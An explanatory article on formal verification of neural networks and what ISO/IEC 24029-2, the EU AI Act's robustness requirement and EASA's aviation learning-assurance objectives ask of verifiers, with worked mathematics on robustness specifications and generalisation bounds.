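# Neural network verification and what standards ask of it

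## What are neural network verification and formal assessment?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a network behaves as specified for every input in a stated set. A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. Formal assessment uses a verifier's results, or those of similar mathematical methods, to judge whether a network is robust or safe enough for its job, usually against a technical standard.

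Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, trace much of the interest in verification to a paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues on image classifiers. It showed that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could change the label that even a very accurate network gave. A car's vision system might fail to recognise a pedestrian for the same reason. More than a dozen verifiers are now available, and since 2020 their developers have entered them in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), covers the use of formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying systems and proving them correct) to assess the robustness of neural networks.

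### A network as a function

To a verifier, a network is a function $f: \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m$. A list of $n$ numbers goes in and a list of $m$ numbers comes out. For an image classifier the inputs are pixel intensities and the outputs are scores, one per class, of which the highest decides the label. In between sit layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds a constant and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. Most verification methods assume that this function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit:

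$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The ReLU function passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once training has set the weights, the network is a fixed, very long formula.

ReLUs make the formula hard to reason about because each one can either pass its input through or output zero. If we fixed in advance which of these each ReLU does, the network would reduce to linear arithmetic, which is easy to reason about. But 300 ReLUs have up to $2^{300}$ combined patterns, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Much of the work in designing verifiers goes into avoiding having to check these patterns one by one.

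### The verification problem

A specification has two parts: a set $D$ of allowed inputs and a condition $P$ on the outputs. The verification problem is to decide whether

$$\text{for every } x \in D,\ f(x) \text{ satisfies } P.$$

An input in $D$ whose output breaks $P$ is a counterexample, and a single one makes the statement false.

The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, is about preventing collisions between aircraft. Its network takes five measurements of the geometry and speeds of two aircraft and gives one of five advisories: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the software wrote specifications for it. One specification, as Cordeiro and colleagues describe it, is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. For this specification, $D$ is a box, with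 an interval for each of the five measurements, and $P$ is a comparison between output scores.

Nobody can write a rule like that for "this image shows a pedestrian", because no formula picks out all the images of pedestrians. The usual substitute is local robustness, which *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes as the specification in most existing work. It starts from one reference input $x^*$, say a photograph, and a perturbation radius $\epsilon$. The allowed inputs are then

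$$D = \{x : \|x - x^*\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The norm marked with the infinity sign measures the largest change to any single number. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, a radius of 1/255 lets every pixel value move up or down by one level, all at the same time. The condition $P$ is that the label stays the same as at $x^*$. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, put this in a form that suits computation. If $c$ is the class of $x^*$, the verifier has to show that

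$$f(x)_c - f(x)_i \ge 0 \quad \text{for every class } i \text{ and every } x \in D.$$

So a guaranteed lower limit above zero on the differences between the output for $c$ and the outputs for the other classes is enough, and a verifier does not need to compute the exact outputs.

For networks that output a quantity instead of a label, it makes more sense to define robustness as a guarantee that changing the input by at most $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most some small $\delta$. Global robustness extends the guarantee from one reference input to all inputs, which is more desirable but much harder to prove. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), global robustness verifiers cannot handle networks as large as local ones can, and people commonly estimate global robustness by checking local robustness around a set of inputs.

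In practice a verifier reads the network from a file in a format called ONNX and the specification from a file in a language called VNN-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example in which one line of mathematics, stating local robustness for a small image, becomes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. They also point out that the ONNX documentation covers the convolution operator, a basic part of image networks, in one sentence with no proper mathematical definition. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines the specification language rigorously but notes that ONNX still lacks a formal semantics, an exact account of what each operation computes. In principle, two tools could therefore read the same ONNX file and prove things about slightly different functions.

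### Proof over a region, tests at points

A toy network shows what a proof adds to testing. It has one input between 0 and 1 and three ReLUs:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5005) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.501)$$

The specification is that the output never rises above zero. The output is zero almost everywhere, but it has a bump between 0.5 and 0.501. A tester who tries 100 random inputs will miss the bump about nine times in ten. A verifier can use the formula to see that the slope changes only at 0.5, 0.5005 and 0.501. The function is therefore a straight line on each of the four stretches between 0 and 1, and a straight line is highest at one of its ends. This means the verifier only has to evaluate the function at the five endpoints, and the output at 0.5005 is 0.0005, which is a counterexample. If there were no bump, the same five evaluations would prove that the specification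 holds for all of the infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1.

Testing is far harder with real images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or change by one level up or down, the region around a single image contains up to $3^{3072}$ images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

The introduction to ISO/IEC 24029-2 makes the same distinction: statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its level of performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis. It presents formal methods as a complement to other methods. That seems right, because a test can run the actual program on the actual machine, with the camera and the rest of the product attached, while a proof covers only the network's formula.

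### Proved, violated or unknown

A verifier returns one of three answers. "Proved" means the specification holds for every input in the region. "Violated" comes with a counterexample. "Unknown" means the program reached no conclusion, perhaps because it ran out of time or its estimates were too loose, so the network may or may not meet the specification. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes the three answers as 1, −1 and 0.

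Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that tools score 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, none for an unknown or a timeout, and lose 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, because anyone can check one by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to check, so a false one may go unnoticed until another tool finds a counterexample.

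Two words describe how far one can rely on a verifier. It is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if it proves every true property, given enough time and memory. Each can fail without the other:

- Complete but not sound: a program searches for counterexamples and reports "proved" whenever it finds none. As Szász and colleagues observe, it will never miss a true property, but it will also pass false ones whose counterexamples it overlooked.
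- Sound but not complete: a program has to show that $x - x \le 0.5$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated. It calculates that the difference could be as large as 1 and returns "unknown", although the difference is always 0.

Soundness is indispensable for safety evidence, because an unsound "proved" is worse than no answer. Completeness takes a lot of computation. Deciding local robustness exactly is NP-hard, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable in the worst case as networks grow. Fast verifiers mainly use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits layer by layer. Complete verifiers add branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller cases. Complete verifiers have improved over the years, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that challenging properties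 often remain out of reach with a reasonable amount of computation.

### What a standard can require

A technical standard sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Experts agree on it by consensus, and a recognised body approves it. Under the drafting rules that ISO/IEC (2021) set for their own publications, the verb in a provision shows how binding it is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which must be met to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters think particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission. If a standard contained the invented clauses "the developer shall state the perturbation radius" and "the developer should use a formal method", a company could ignore the second and still claim to conform, but not the first. Unlike an International Standard, a Technical Report cannot contain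 requirements or recommendations.

The same rules let drafters include only requirements that someone can verify objectively. They exclude phrases such as "sufficiently strong", and a document may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test method can check the claim in a reasonably short time. On a strict reading, the rules would probably exclude a requirement that a neural network be robust to anything it meets in use, but allow a requirement that the developer state a region and report the verifier's result for it.

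ISO's *Consumers and Standards* explains that standards, unlike legislation, are voluntary. But a law can name a standard outright, which makes the standard binding in that jurisdiction. A law can also tell the authorities to presume that a product is lawful if it meets a listed standard.

Aviation has a well-developed version of the second arrangement. A means of compliance is a method that a regulator accepts for showing that a product or organisation meets a rule. *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explains that the Basic Regulation and its implementing rules are binding, but the acceptable means of compliance that the agency adopts are not. Authorities must nevertheless recognise anyone who follows these means as complying with the law. A company that chooses another route loses that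 presumption and has to demonstrate compliance itself, so a non-binding document can still have considerable influence. For airborne software, both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) point to DO-178C, an industry standard that consists of objectives, activities for meeting them and descriptions of the evidence.

How much evidence a product needs depends on its assurance level, a grade of required rigour based on how severe a failure would be. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists 71 objectives for software at level A, where failure could be catastrophic, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D, where the effects are minor. Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none. The FAA expects applicants to satisfy every objective for the level, according to its *AC 20-115D* (2017). ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a similar scheme,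 with four levels that run from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent, according to the definition reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*. In a paper for a 2026 regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the European agency EASA argued that assurance effort for AI should also match the safety risk, as well as the degree of reliance on the AI system.

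The evidence often goes into a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) describes how developers of automated vehicles build one by breaking the top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each, and recording the context in which each claim holds. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), developers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is decommissioned.

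A verifier's result would sit near the bottom of such an argument. For the ACAS Xu rule about an intruder straight ahead, the evidence would be the answer "proved", and the context would have to include at least two assumptions that the proof doesn't establish: that the sensors report the intruder's position correctly, and that the network on the aircraft is the one in the file.

### Where a requirement and a proof can come apart

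If a manufacturer offers a regulator the answer "proved" as evidence that a network is robust, the strength of that evidence depends on details that the answer doesn't include.

If a verifier cannot finish on a network as large as the product's, it supplies no evidence. It may also settle most of the specifications but leave some unknown, and a clause that provides only for pass and fail does not tell an engineer how to handle the unknown ones. A proof of local robustness covers only a small region around one recorded input, while the people who write requirements usually care about conditions of use, such as rain, glare or unusual traffic.

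Hardware matters because the proof normally treats the network as exact arithmetic on real numbers, while the product runs it in finite precision on a particular chip. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the exact network but not for the deployed one. A verifier is also a program with bugs like any other, and it can report "proved" in error. A regulator who lets its output replace other checks needs grounds for trusting it, and tool qualification is meant to supply them.

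## What does ISO/IEC 24029-2 ask of formal methods?

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is a 23-page International Standard, published in August 2023, on how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust. The ISO/IEC proposal that started the project described validation by experiment as uncertain, because a network that performs well on some inputs may not perform well on others. It proposed guidance to help engineers decide which property they need, state it in terms that a formal method can prove, explain the proved property at a higher level, and choose a method that suits the property.

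The standard is the second part of a series. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a Technical Report that surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. Arnault Ioualalen, who edits the whole series, has a commercial interest in the subject because he is chief executive of Numalis, which sells software for validating AI.

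Part 2 costs 135 Swiss francs. The free preview contains the introduction, the definitions, clause 5 as far as 5.4.1, and only the headings of the rest. A non-binding guide from Spain's agency for supervising AI, AESIA (2025), paraphrases much of the later clauses, but it cites a 2021 committee draft, so some of its wording may be out of date. The December 2025 draft of Part 3 also refers to specific later clauses. These two documents are decent evidence of what a clause covers, but they don't reliably show whether it says "shall" or "should".

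### Two claims in the introduction

The introduction states that proving robustness takes some form of formal analysis. This limits what counts as proof but doesn't require developers to prove robustness, so they can still demonstrate it statistically. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 more modestly describes formal methods as a way to deal with conditions that vary locally, while statistical methods can explore the variations more widely.

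The other claim is that formal methods can have scalability issues but are still applicable to all types of neural networks. This is true only in a weak sense, since even a verifier that always returns "unknown" counts as applicable. AESIA's guide makes the more cautious claim that at least one formal method can analyse most types of data, but that a table mixing numbers, symbols and text may rule formal methods out. According to the guide, enclosing the possible values in boxes handles millions of neurons per second but is too imprecise to verify robustness, while semidefinite relaxation is more precise but does not scale to large architectures. In one of the guide's worked examples, the provider of a system that ranks employees for promotion finds no suitable formal method and uses statistical and empirical ones instead.

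### The domain

Proving something about a set of inputs requires defining the set first. The standard calls this set the domain, which consists of the possible inputs to a network, characterised by attributes of the environment. In one of its examples, a system that captures faces, the attributes include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically needs more than 70% of the face to be visible.

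Clause 5.2 requires clearly defined attributes. According to the clause, this means that the domain contains "bounded objects", which can be represented by a finite number of attributes. This is easy to satisfy, since any image of a fixed size is a bounded object. The attributes must still be clear, so "daylight" would probably fail, while a range of light levels in lux would pass. The clause also recommends that the domain be specified well enough for the system to do its task, that the training data be representative of the data expected in use, and that the attributes have limits in the robustness specification.

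A verifier can't use a range in lux directly, because it needs limits on the network's numerical inputs. The standard's approach is to verify robustness to environmental changes through "relevant proxy specifications". It gives the example of a medical scanner whose patients never lie in exactly the same position twice. A proxy for this variation in position might be a rotation of the image by a few degrees. The public clauses contain no test of whether a proxy is good.

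AESIA's guide goes further than the standard on global robustness by advising providers of high-risk systems to verify both local and global properties. The standard notes that global properties are harder to specify when individual inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning of their own.

### Four kinds of property

Clause 5 names four properties and pairs each with a criterion, meaning a rule for deciding whether the property holds.

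Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs vary over a domain. The local robustness that most verifiers check is a stability property. A developer can ask whether the variation is under a given threshold (a closed question) or what the largest stable domain is (an open question). The standard's example of a local property is that every image made by rotating a photograph of a car by up to 5 degrees still gets the label "car". The stability criterion has to hold across the whole domain, so a perfect score on a test set does not satisfy it. The criterion also relies on knowing the right output in advance. The standard recommends the criterion for any decision that a network makes, such as classification, and advises against using it on chaotic systems, except to compare networks.

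Sensitivity is about how much the output varies, which matters when the output is a quantity. One way to write a sensitivity property is

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in D,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest acceptable change. AESIA describe the criterion as typically a threshold on the variation allowed within a specific range of inputs. Their example is an insulin pump controlled by AI, which must keep its doses within the manufacturer's recommended limits.

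Relevance ranks the inputs by their impact on the output. For a photograph of a car, one might check that the pixels showing the car matter more than those showing the road. According to AESIA, a person can check the ranking, or it can be compared automatically with previously validated references. Two networks can rank their inputs differently and both be valid, so a comparison needs a way to resolve disagreements, such as a vote. According to the draft of Part 3, a relevance analysis is valid for only one input at a time and depends on subjective human interpretation. A formal method might prove that one input has more influence than another, but it cannot prove that the input should have more influence.

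Reachability concerns a network that acts repeatedly on its surroundings. The question is whether the system can get into a given set of states, which may be goals or failures. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $g$ describes how the environment responds to the network's output, then

$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, f(s_t)),$$

and a safety property would be that no permitted starting state ever leads to a failure state. For a collision avoidance network such as ACAS Xu, the failure states would be those in which the two aircraft are too close. Checking advisories one at a time doesn't establish this, because a series of individually reasonable advisories could still end in a collision. Proof is especially attractive here. The draft of Part 3 concedes that sampling can miss sequences that lead to the states in question, and that the probability of having missed one is difficult to assess. The price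 is that somebody has to supply $g$, and the proof is only as good as that model of the environment.

### The methods on the list

The headings of clause 6.2 list solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis (in deterministic and non-deterministic environments) and model checking. A solver turns each computation in the network into a constraint and looks for an input that satisfies all the constraints but violates the property. AESIA notes that some activation functions, such as the sigmoid, are too complex to encode exactly, so solvers approximate them. Abstract interpretation encloses the inputs in a simple geometric shape and computes a shape that contains all the possible outputs. Its simplest form is bound propagation with boxes. Reachability analysis computes which states a system could reach over time. Model checking explores the states of a formal model of the system, and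 AESIA mentions it for recurrent networks, which keep an internal state between inputs.

People can use the label "formal method" very loosely. Another of AESIA's worked examples is a system that detects false police reports. Its provider builds a function from word counts that gives the right result for every report in a control group, compares the AI system's predictions with the function's results, and calls this an incomplete formal method. A formal method is meant to provide proof, and this comparison, though it may be useful, proves nothing about a report that nobody has tried.

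### From design to operation

Clause 7 follows the network through its life cycle. Its headings, together with AESIA's guide and the draft of Part 3, give a fair idea of the content:

- During design and development, the developer identifies the features that the network recognises and checks separability, which presumably means how well the network keeps the classes apart.
- During verification and validation, the developer covers parts of the input domain and measures the impact of perturbations. AESIA note that a formal method needs a function that describes how the disturbance changes the input, with a parameter of limited range. For droplets on a camera lens, someone would have to write that function first.
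- At deployment, the concern is arithmetic. A compiler may reorder or replace operations, reduce the numerical precision or change the rounding, and any of these can affect robustness.
- In operation, the subjects are robustness on the domain of operation and changes in robustness. AESIA's advice for this stage is to alert the operator or switch to a safety mode when robustness falls below the required level. They add that formal methods can be used here, but tend to need more processing, memory and power than other approaches.

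### Requirements and recommendations

The published text up to clause 5.4.1 has five sentences in which "shall" imposes a requirement on the assessment. The ISO/IEC draft that national bodies voted on between July and October 2022 had three.

| Requirement in the 2023 edition | Wording in the 2022 draft |
|---|---|
| Clearly defined attributes determine the domain (5.2) | "needs to", if the domain is to be of practical use |
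| Anyone proving that a network still performs well on noisy inputs expresses a stability property (5.3.1) | "shall" |
| A stability criterion defines at least the input and output value spaces and the expected property (5.3.2) | "shall" |
| Networks compared on stability perform the same task, on the same domain, with the same objective (5.3.2) | "need to" |
| A sensitivity analysis covers a domain, when a developer uses one to determine whether a network stays bounded (5.4.1) | "shall", without the "when" |

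The last change is important because the draft could be read as requiring sensitivity analysis from anyone who wanted to prove that a network stays bounded. The published sentence applies only to those who have already chosen that method.

None of the five sentences requires a developer to use a formal method. They apply only once a developer decides to define a domain, prove a property or compare two networks. Even for the stability criterion, the text says only that formal methods "can" check it. A company could comply with every applicable sentence by taking a single photograph of a car, choosing a radius of 1/255 and stating that the label must not change.

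Editing also introduced some apparent mistakes. The draft described sensitivity as responding to informative changes in the input. The published note reverses this, describing a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its outputs when input changes are informative. The draft also defined a "model", in the context of model checking, as the formal expression of a theory, but the published edition gives that definition to "model checking", which is a technique. Engineers will see what the drafters meant, but the errors are a problem for an assessor who has to apply the definitions literally.

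### What the standard leaves open

The public text does not specify a perturbation radius, a number of regions, or how large a network a method must be able to handle. The 5 degrees of rotation are part of an example, and the heading "Covering parts of the input domain" does not indicate how large the parts should be.

The introduction lists an inconclusive result as a possible outcome, but the published part of clause 5 has no rule for handling one, and no later heading mentions it. If a verifier returns "unknown" at a radius of 4/255, the developer could shrink the radius until the answer becomes "proved" and report only that result, without breaking any of the five requirements. Requiring developers to report every attempt would close this gap with little extra work.

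The developer also chooses the pass thresholds. A stability criterion has to include the expected property, but the public clauses set no minimum. The draft of Part 3 still lets the developer choose the threshold, but requires them to set it before the assessment and justify it in the documentation.

Neither the published requirements nor the list of headings covers whether the verifier can be trusted. Nothing in them requires the tool to be sound or anyone to check its proofs. Aviation handles this through tool qualification.

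The standard does cover finite-precision arithmetic. The draft of Part 3 refers readers to clause 7.4 of Part 2 on changes of arithmetic and the reordering of numerical expressions, and requires statistical assessments at deployment to take both into account where applicable. AESIA explain that a verifier can allow for rounding errors, though many do not, and that it can account for a changed order of operations only if each operation rounds correctly under IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Readers would need the paid text to find out whether clause 7.4 requires anyone to use such a verifier.

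### Its weight under the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC list Part 2 as a published first edition, with no revision under way. The draft of Part 3 has been through its enquiry vote and cites Part 2 as a normative reference, so anyone claiming conformity to Part 3 will have to treat some of Part 2's content as requirements.

The European Union's AI Act is the law most likely to give such standards force. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. It does not mention formal methods or proof.

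The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each published standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard brings a presumption of conformity only once it is referenced there.

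For robustness, that process has barely started. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21* lists robustness as a separate item in the request. The first attempt, prEN 18229-2, was a draft covering both accuracy and robustness, with a comment period closing on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards body ISS (2025). AESIA's December 2025 guide still presents that draft as the future foundation for assessing robustness, but CEN and CENELEC have since split it up. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed Part 2 of the framework as a standard on transparency. Accuracy moved to Part 4 and robustness to Part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives Part 5 a start date of 4 August 2026 and lists no draft, whereas the part on logging already went out for enquiry in May.

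In late 2026 there is no harmonised standard for the robustness requirement in Article 15, and no public draft of Part 5 that could cite ISO/IEC 24029-2 or call for formal methods. A company can offer a verifier's proof as evidence that its system is robust, but following ISO/IEC 24029-2 does not create a presumption that the system complies.

CEN and CENELEC could also adopt Part 2 itself as a European standard. ISO/IEC prepared it with the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, and Part 1 has had a European edition since 2023. But Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* page shows the adoption of Part 2 at a preliminary stage that closed in January 2023, and Portail Qualité's 2026 overview lists the series only among international standards. Even if Part 2 were adopted, it would not give a presumption of conformity unless its reference was published in the Official Journal.

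*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises the existing guidance as highly generic and considers it unlikely that Part 3 of the series alone could supply enough detail for the many contexts in which companies use AI. It warns that providers would have to interpret too much and might implement the rules arbitrarily. The freedom to choose any radius and any number of regions illustrates this problem.

Anyone who wants Part 5, on robustness, to be more specific may have to propose changes before the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional and temporary measure, that AI standards can skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive, with comments from the enquiry held over for the next version. If Part 5 takes that route, rules on verifiers proposed during the enquiry would come too late for the first edition.

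## What do aviation rules and draft standards ask?

Neither Europe nor the United States has a finished rule for certifying neural networks on aircraft. A company that wants approval has to work from EASA's concept paper and proposed specifications, a draft industry standard, or terms it agrees with the FAA for its own project. The concept paper is the best guide to what a verifier could contribute, because EASA lists numbered objectives in it and suggests ways to meet most of them.

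### Why DO-178C is not enough

DO-178C assumes that engineers write down what the software should do and trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this doesn't work for a neural network. All three work for manufacturers (Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace), so they see certification from the applicant's side.

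Nobody can trace a requirement to an individual weight. Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, also loses its value because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Engineers train the network on powerful computers, with tools that may be unsuitable for an aircraft, so the version that flies can differ subtly from the one they trained.

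### Learning assurance and the W

EASA asks for learning assurance, which Issue 2 of its concept paper (March 2024) defines as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The result must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, with "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Generalisation means performing well on data outside the training set.

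Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements descending to code on the left and tests climbing back up on the right. EASA turns the V into a W, because the network needs verifying once after training and again after engineers have converted it for the aircraft. The main steps are:

1. The applicant captures the requirements and defines the operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of conditions under which the network has to work. For a camera, the ODD might include ranges of brightness, contrast and blur.
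2. The applicant collects and labels data, checks that they represent the ODD, and divides them into independent sets for training, validation and testing.
3. The applicant chooses an architecture, sets acceptable levels for performance, stability and robustness, and trains the network.
4. The applicant verifies the trained network, using the test data and other methods.
5. Engineers convert the network into a form that the aircraft's computer can run, which EASA calls the inference model, and verify it again.
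6. The applicant checks that all this verification was complete, and then verifies the requirements in the full system with traditional methods.

The third step closes one of the gaps in ISO/IEC 24029-2, whose public clauses leave the perturbation radius entirely to the developer. Under Objective LM-02, EASA expects the level of perturbation to be representative of the ODD. An applicant who picked a radius of 1/255 would therefore have to relate it to something real, such as camera noise.

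The ODD doesn't translate easily into a specification for a verifier. EASA says that some parameters "will need a semantic approach", especially in computer vision, and that experts should review conditions such as weather and the time of year. Someone would have to turn "fog" into numerical limits on pixel values, as with the attributes in ISO/IEC 24029-2.

### Stability, robustness and generalisation

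Most objectives come with "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's forecast of the evidence that it will accept. These are the objectives closest to what verifiers do:

| Objective in Issue 2 | What the applicant should provide | Anticipated means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | "quantifiable generalisation bounds" | Statistical learning theory, or bounds from a large test set |
| LM-11 | "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms" | Managing the effects of changes in training data, random starting weights and training settings |
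| LM-12 | Verification that the trained model is stable throughout the ODD | Verification cases with expected disturbances, such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | Verification of "the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" | Test cases, including adversarial ones and inputs from outside the ODD; formal methods are "promising" |
| LM-14 | Verification of the generalisation bounds | Recorded evidence from the test data |
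| IMP-06 | Verification that implementation has not "adversely altered the defined model properties" | Specific methods, such as formal methods |
| IMP-09 | Verification of "the stability of the inference model" | The same kinds of cases as for LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Verification of "the robustness of the inference model in adverse conditions" | Test cases, including inputs from outside the ODD |

LM-11 concerns whether training would produce a similar network if engineers replaced some of the training images or started from different random weights. A verifier can't determine this because it examines one finished network.

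LM-12 applies to the finished network and is the closest match to local robustness. Local robustness, as verification researchers use the term, is mostly what EASA calls stability. EASA uses "robustness" for performance under adverse conditions such as snow and fog. A proof that no one-level change in the pixels alters the label would be good evidence for part of LM-12. For LM-13, the same proof would help with deliberately disturbed inputs but not with snow.

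Read literally, LM-12 requires something very like a proof, since only an argument about all inputs can cover a whole ODD. But EASA expects applicants to meet it with verification cases that cover ordinary conditions, singular points, and edge and corner cases. LM-16, on confirming that verification is complete, again requires stability across the whole ODD. For performance, it calls for coverage of every pair of ODD parameters. Suppose an ODD has ten parameters, each divided into five ranges. There are then 45 pairs of parameters and 1,125 combinations of two ranges to cover, compared with nearly 10 million combinations of all ten. Pairwise coverage is a sensible way to plan tests, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once.

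Generalisation involves a different kind of mathematical guarantee. Let $E_{\text{in}}$ be the network's error rate on its training data and $E_{\text{out}}$ its expected error rate in operation. The generalisation gap is

$$G = |E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}}|,$$

and a generalisation bound is a statement of the form

$$P(G < \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance for the gap, not a perturbation radius, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails because the training data happened to be unrepresentative. EASA's example of a bound is

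$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. With $d$ and $N$ both at one million and $\delta$ at 1%, the bound comes to 0.83. This is nearly worthless for an error rate, which can only lie between 0 and 1. To bring the bound down to 0.01, the applicant would need about 124 billion examples.

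EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless an unreasonable amount of data is available. In the meantime, it suggests bounds that come from testing and don't depend on the model's complexity. These can be much smaller. With 100,000 test images, for example, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99% confidence that the error rate in operation will exceed the measured rate by at most 0.005. This holds only if the images are independent samples of the conditions in which the network will operate, which is hard to guarantee for rare weather or an airport that nobody has photographed.

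An applicant needs both a generalisation bound and a verifier's proof. The bound covers all the inputs the network is likely to receive, but it allows some errors. The proof shows that a property holds for every input in a small region, but it gives no information about inputs outside that region.

### Where EASA expects formal methods

Among the objectives on learning and implementation, EASA mentions formal methods at LM-13 and IMP-06.

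Under LM-13, EASA anticipates that formal methods will be a promising means of compliance, although in the current state of research they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". It also suggests a more modest use, in which an optimisation tool like those in some verifiers could imitate an adversary and search for inputs that make the network fail. Developers would add these inputs to the data and retrain, which would probably improve the network but would not provide a proof.

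The wording at IMP-06 is stronger: EASA expects that specific methods, with formal methods as its example, will be "necessary". The objective covers everything that happens to the network between training and flight. Engineers may remove parts that only training needs, change the file format, switch to fixed-point arithmetic or use faster algorithms for convolution. The applicant first lists the properties that should survive these changes and then verifies that they have. One way to state such a property, for a trained network $f$, an inference model $\hat{f}$ and a tolerance $\tau$, is

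$$\|f(x) - \hat{f}(x)\| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the ODD}.$$

Tests can check this condition only on a sample of inputs, which is presumably why EASA wants something stronger. But formal methods are hard to use here, because the tool has to account for the arithmetic of the deployed network, and many verifiers don't. Elsewhere in the paper, EASA allows a weaker option, in which the applicant runs the same test data through both versions and gets the same results.

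EASA doesn't mention formal methods under LM-12 or IMP-09, the two objectives on the stability of the network, although today's verifiers are best suited to these objectives. It doesn't explain the omission. The wording doesn't prevent an applicant from offering a proof, since "verification cases" could presumably include regions as well as points, but the applicant would have to persuade EASA of this.

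*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) more broadly criticizes the lack of regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to achieve EASA's objectives. This criticism seems fair for verifiers, because EASA names a class of methods but does not say which properties to prove, how many regions to cover or what to do when a verifier returns "unknown".

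### From concept paper to rules

EASA describes Issue 2 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA nevertheless already applies the objectives to early applicants through special conditions and certification review items, which are documents for handling matters that existing rules don't cover.

On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 3 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. According to a personal essay, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), learning assurance and the W-shaped process are still central to the 239-page draft. The objective numbers above are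 from Issue 2, and a final Issue 3 could change them.

EASA is developing the binding framework through a separate rulemaking task, RMT.0742. It opened the framework to consultation on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as a set of detailed specifications responding to the part of the EU AI Act that contains Article 15 on robustness. These specifications are for aviation, while CEN and CENELEC are still working on a general standard for that article.

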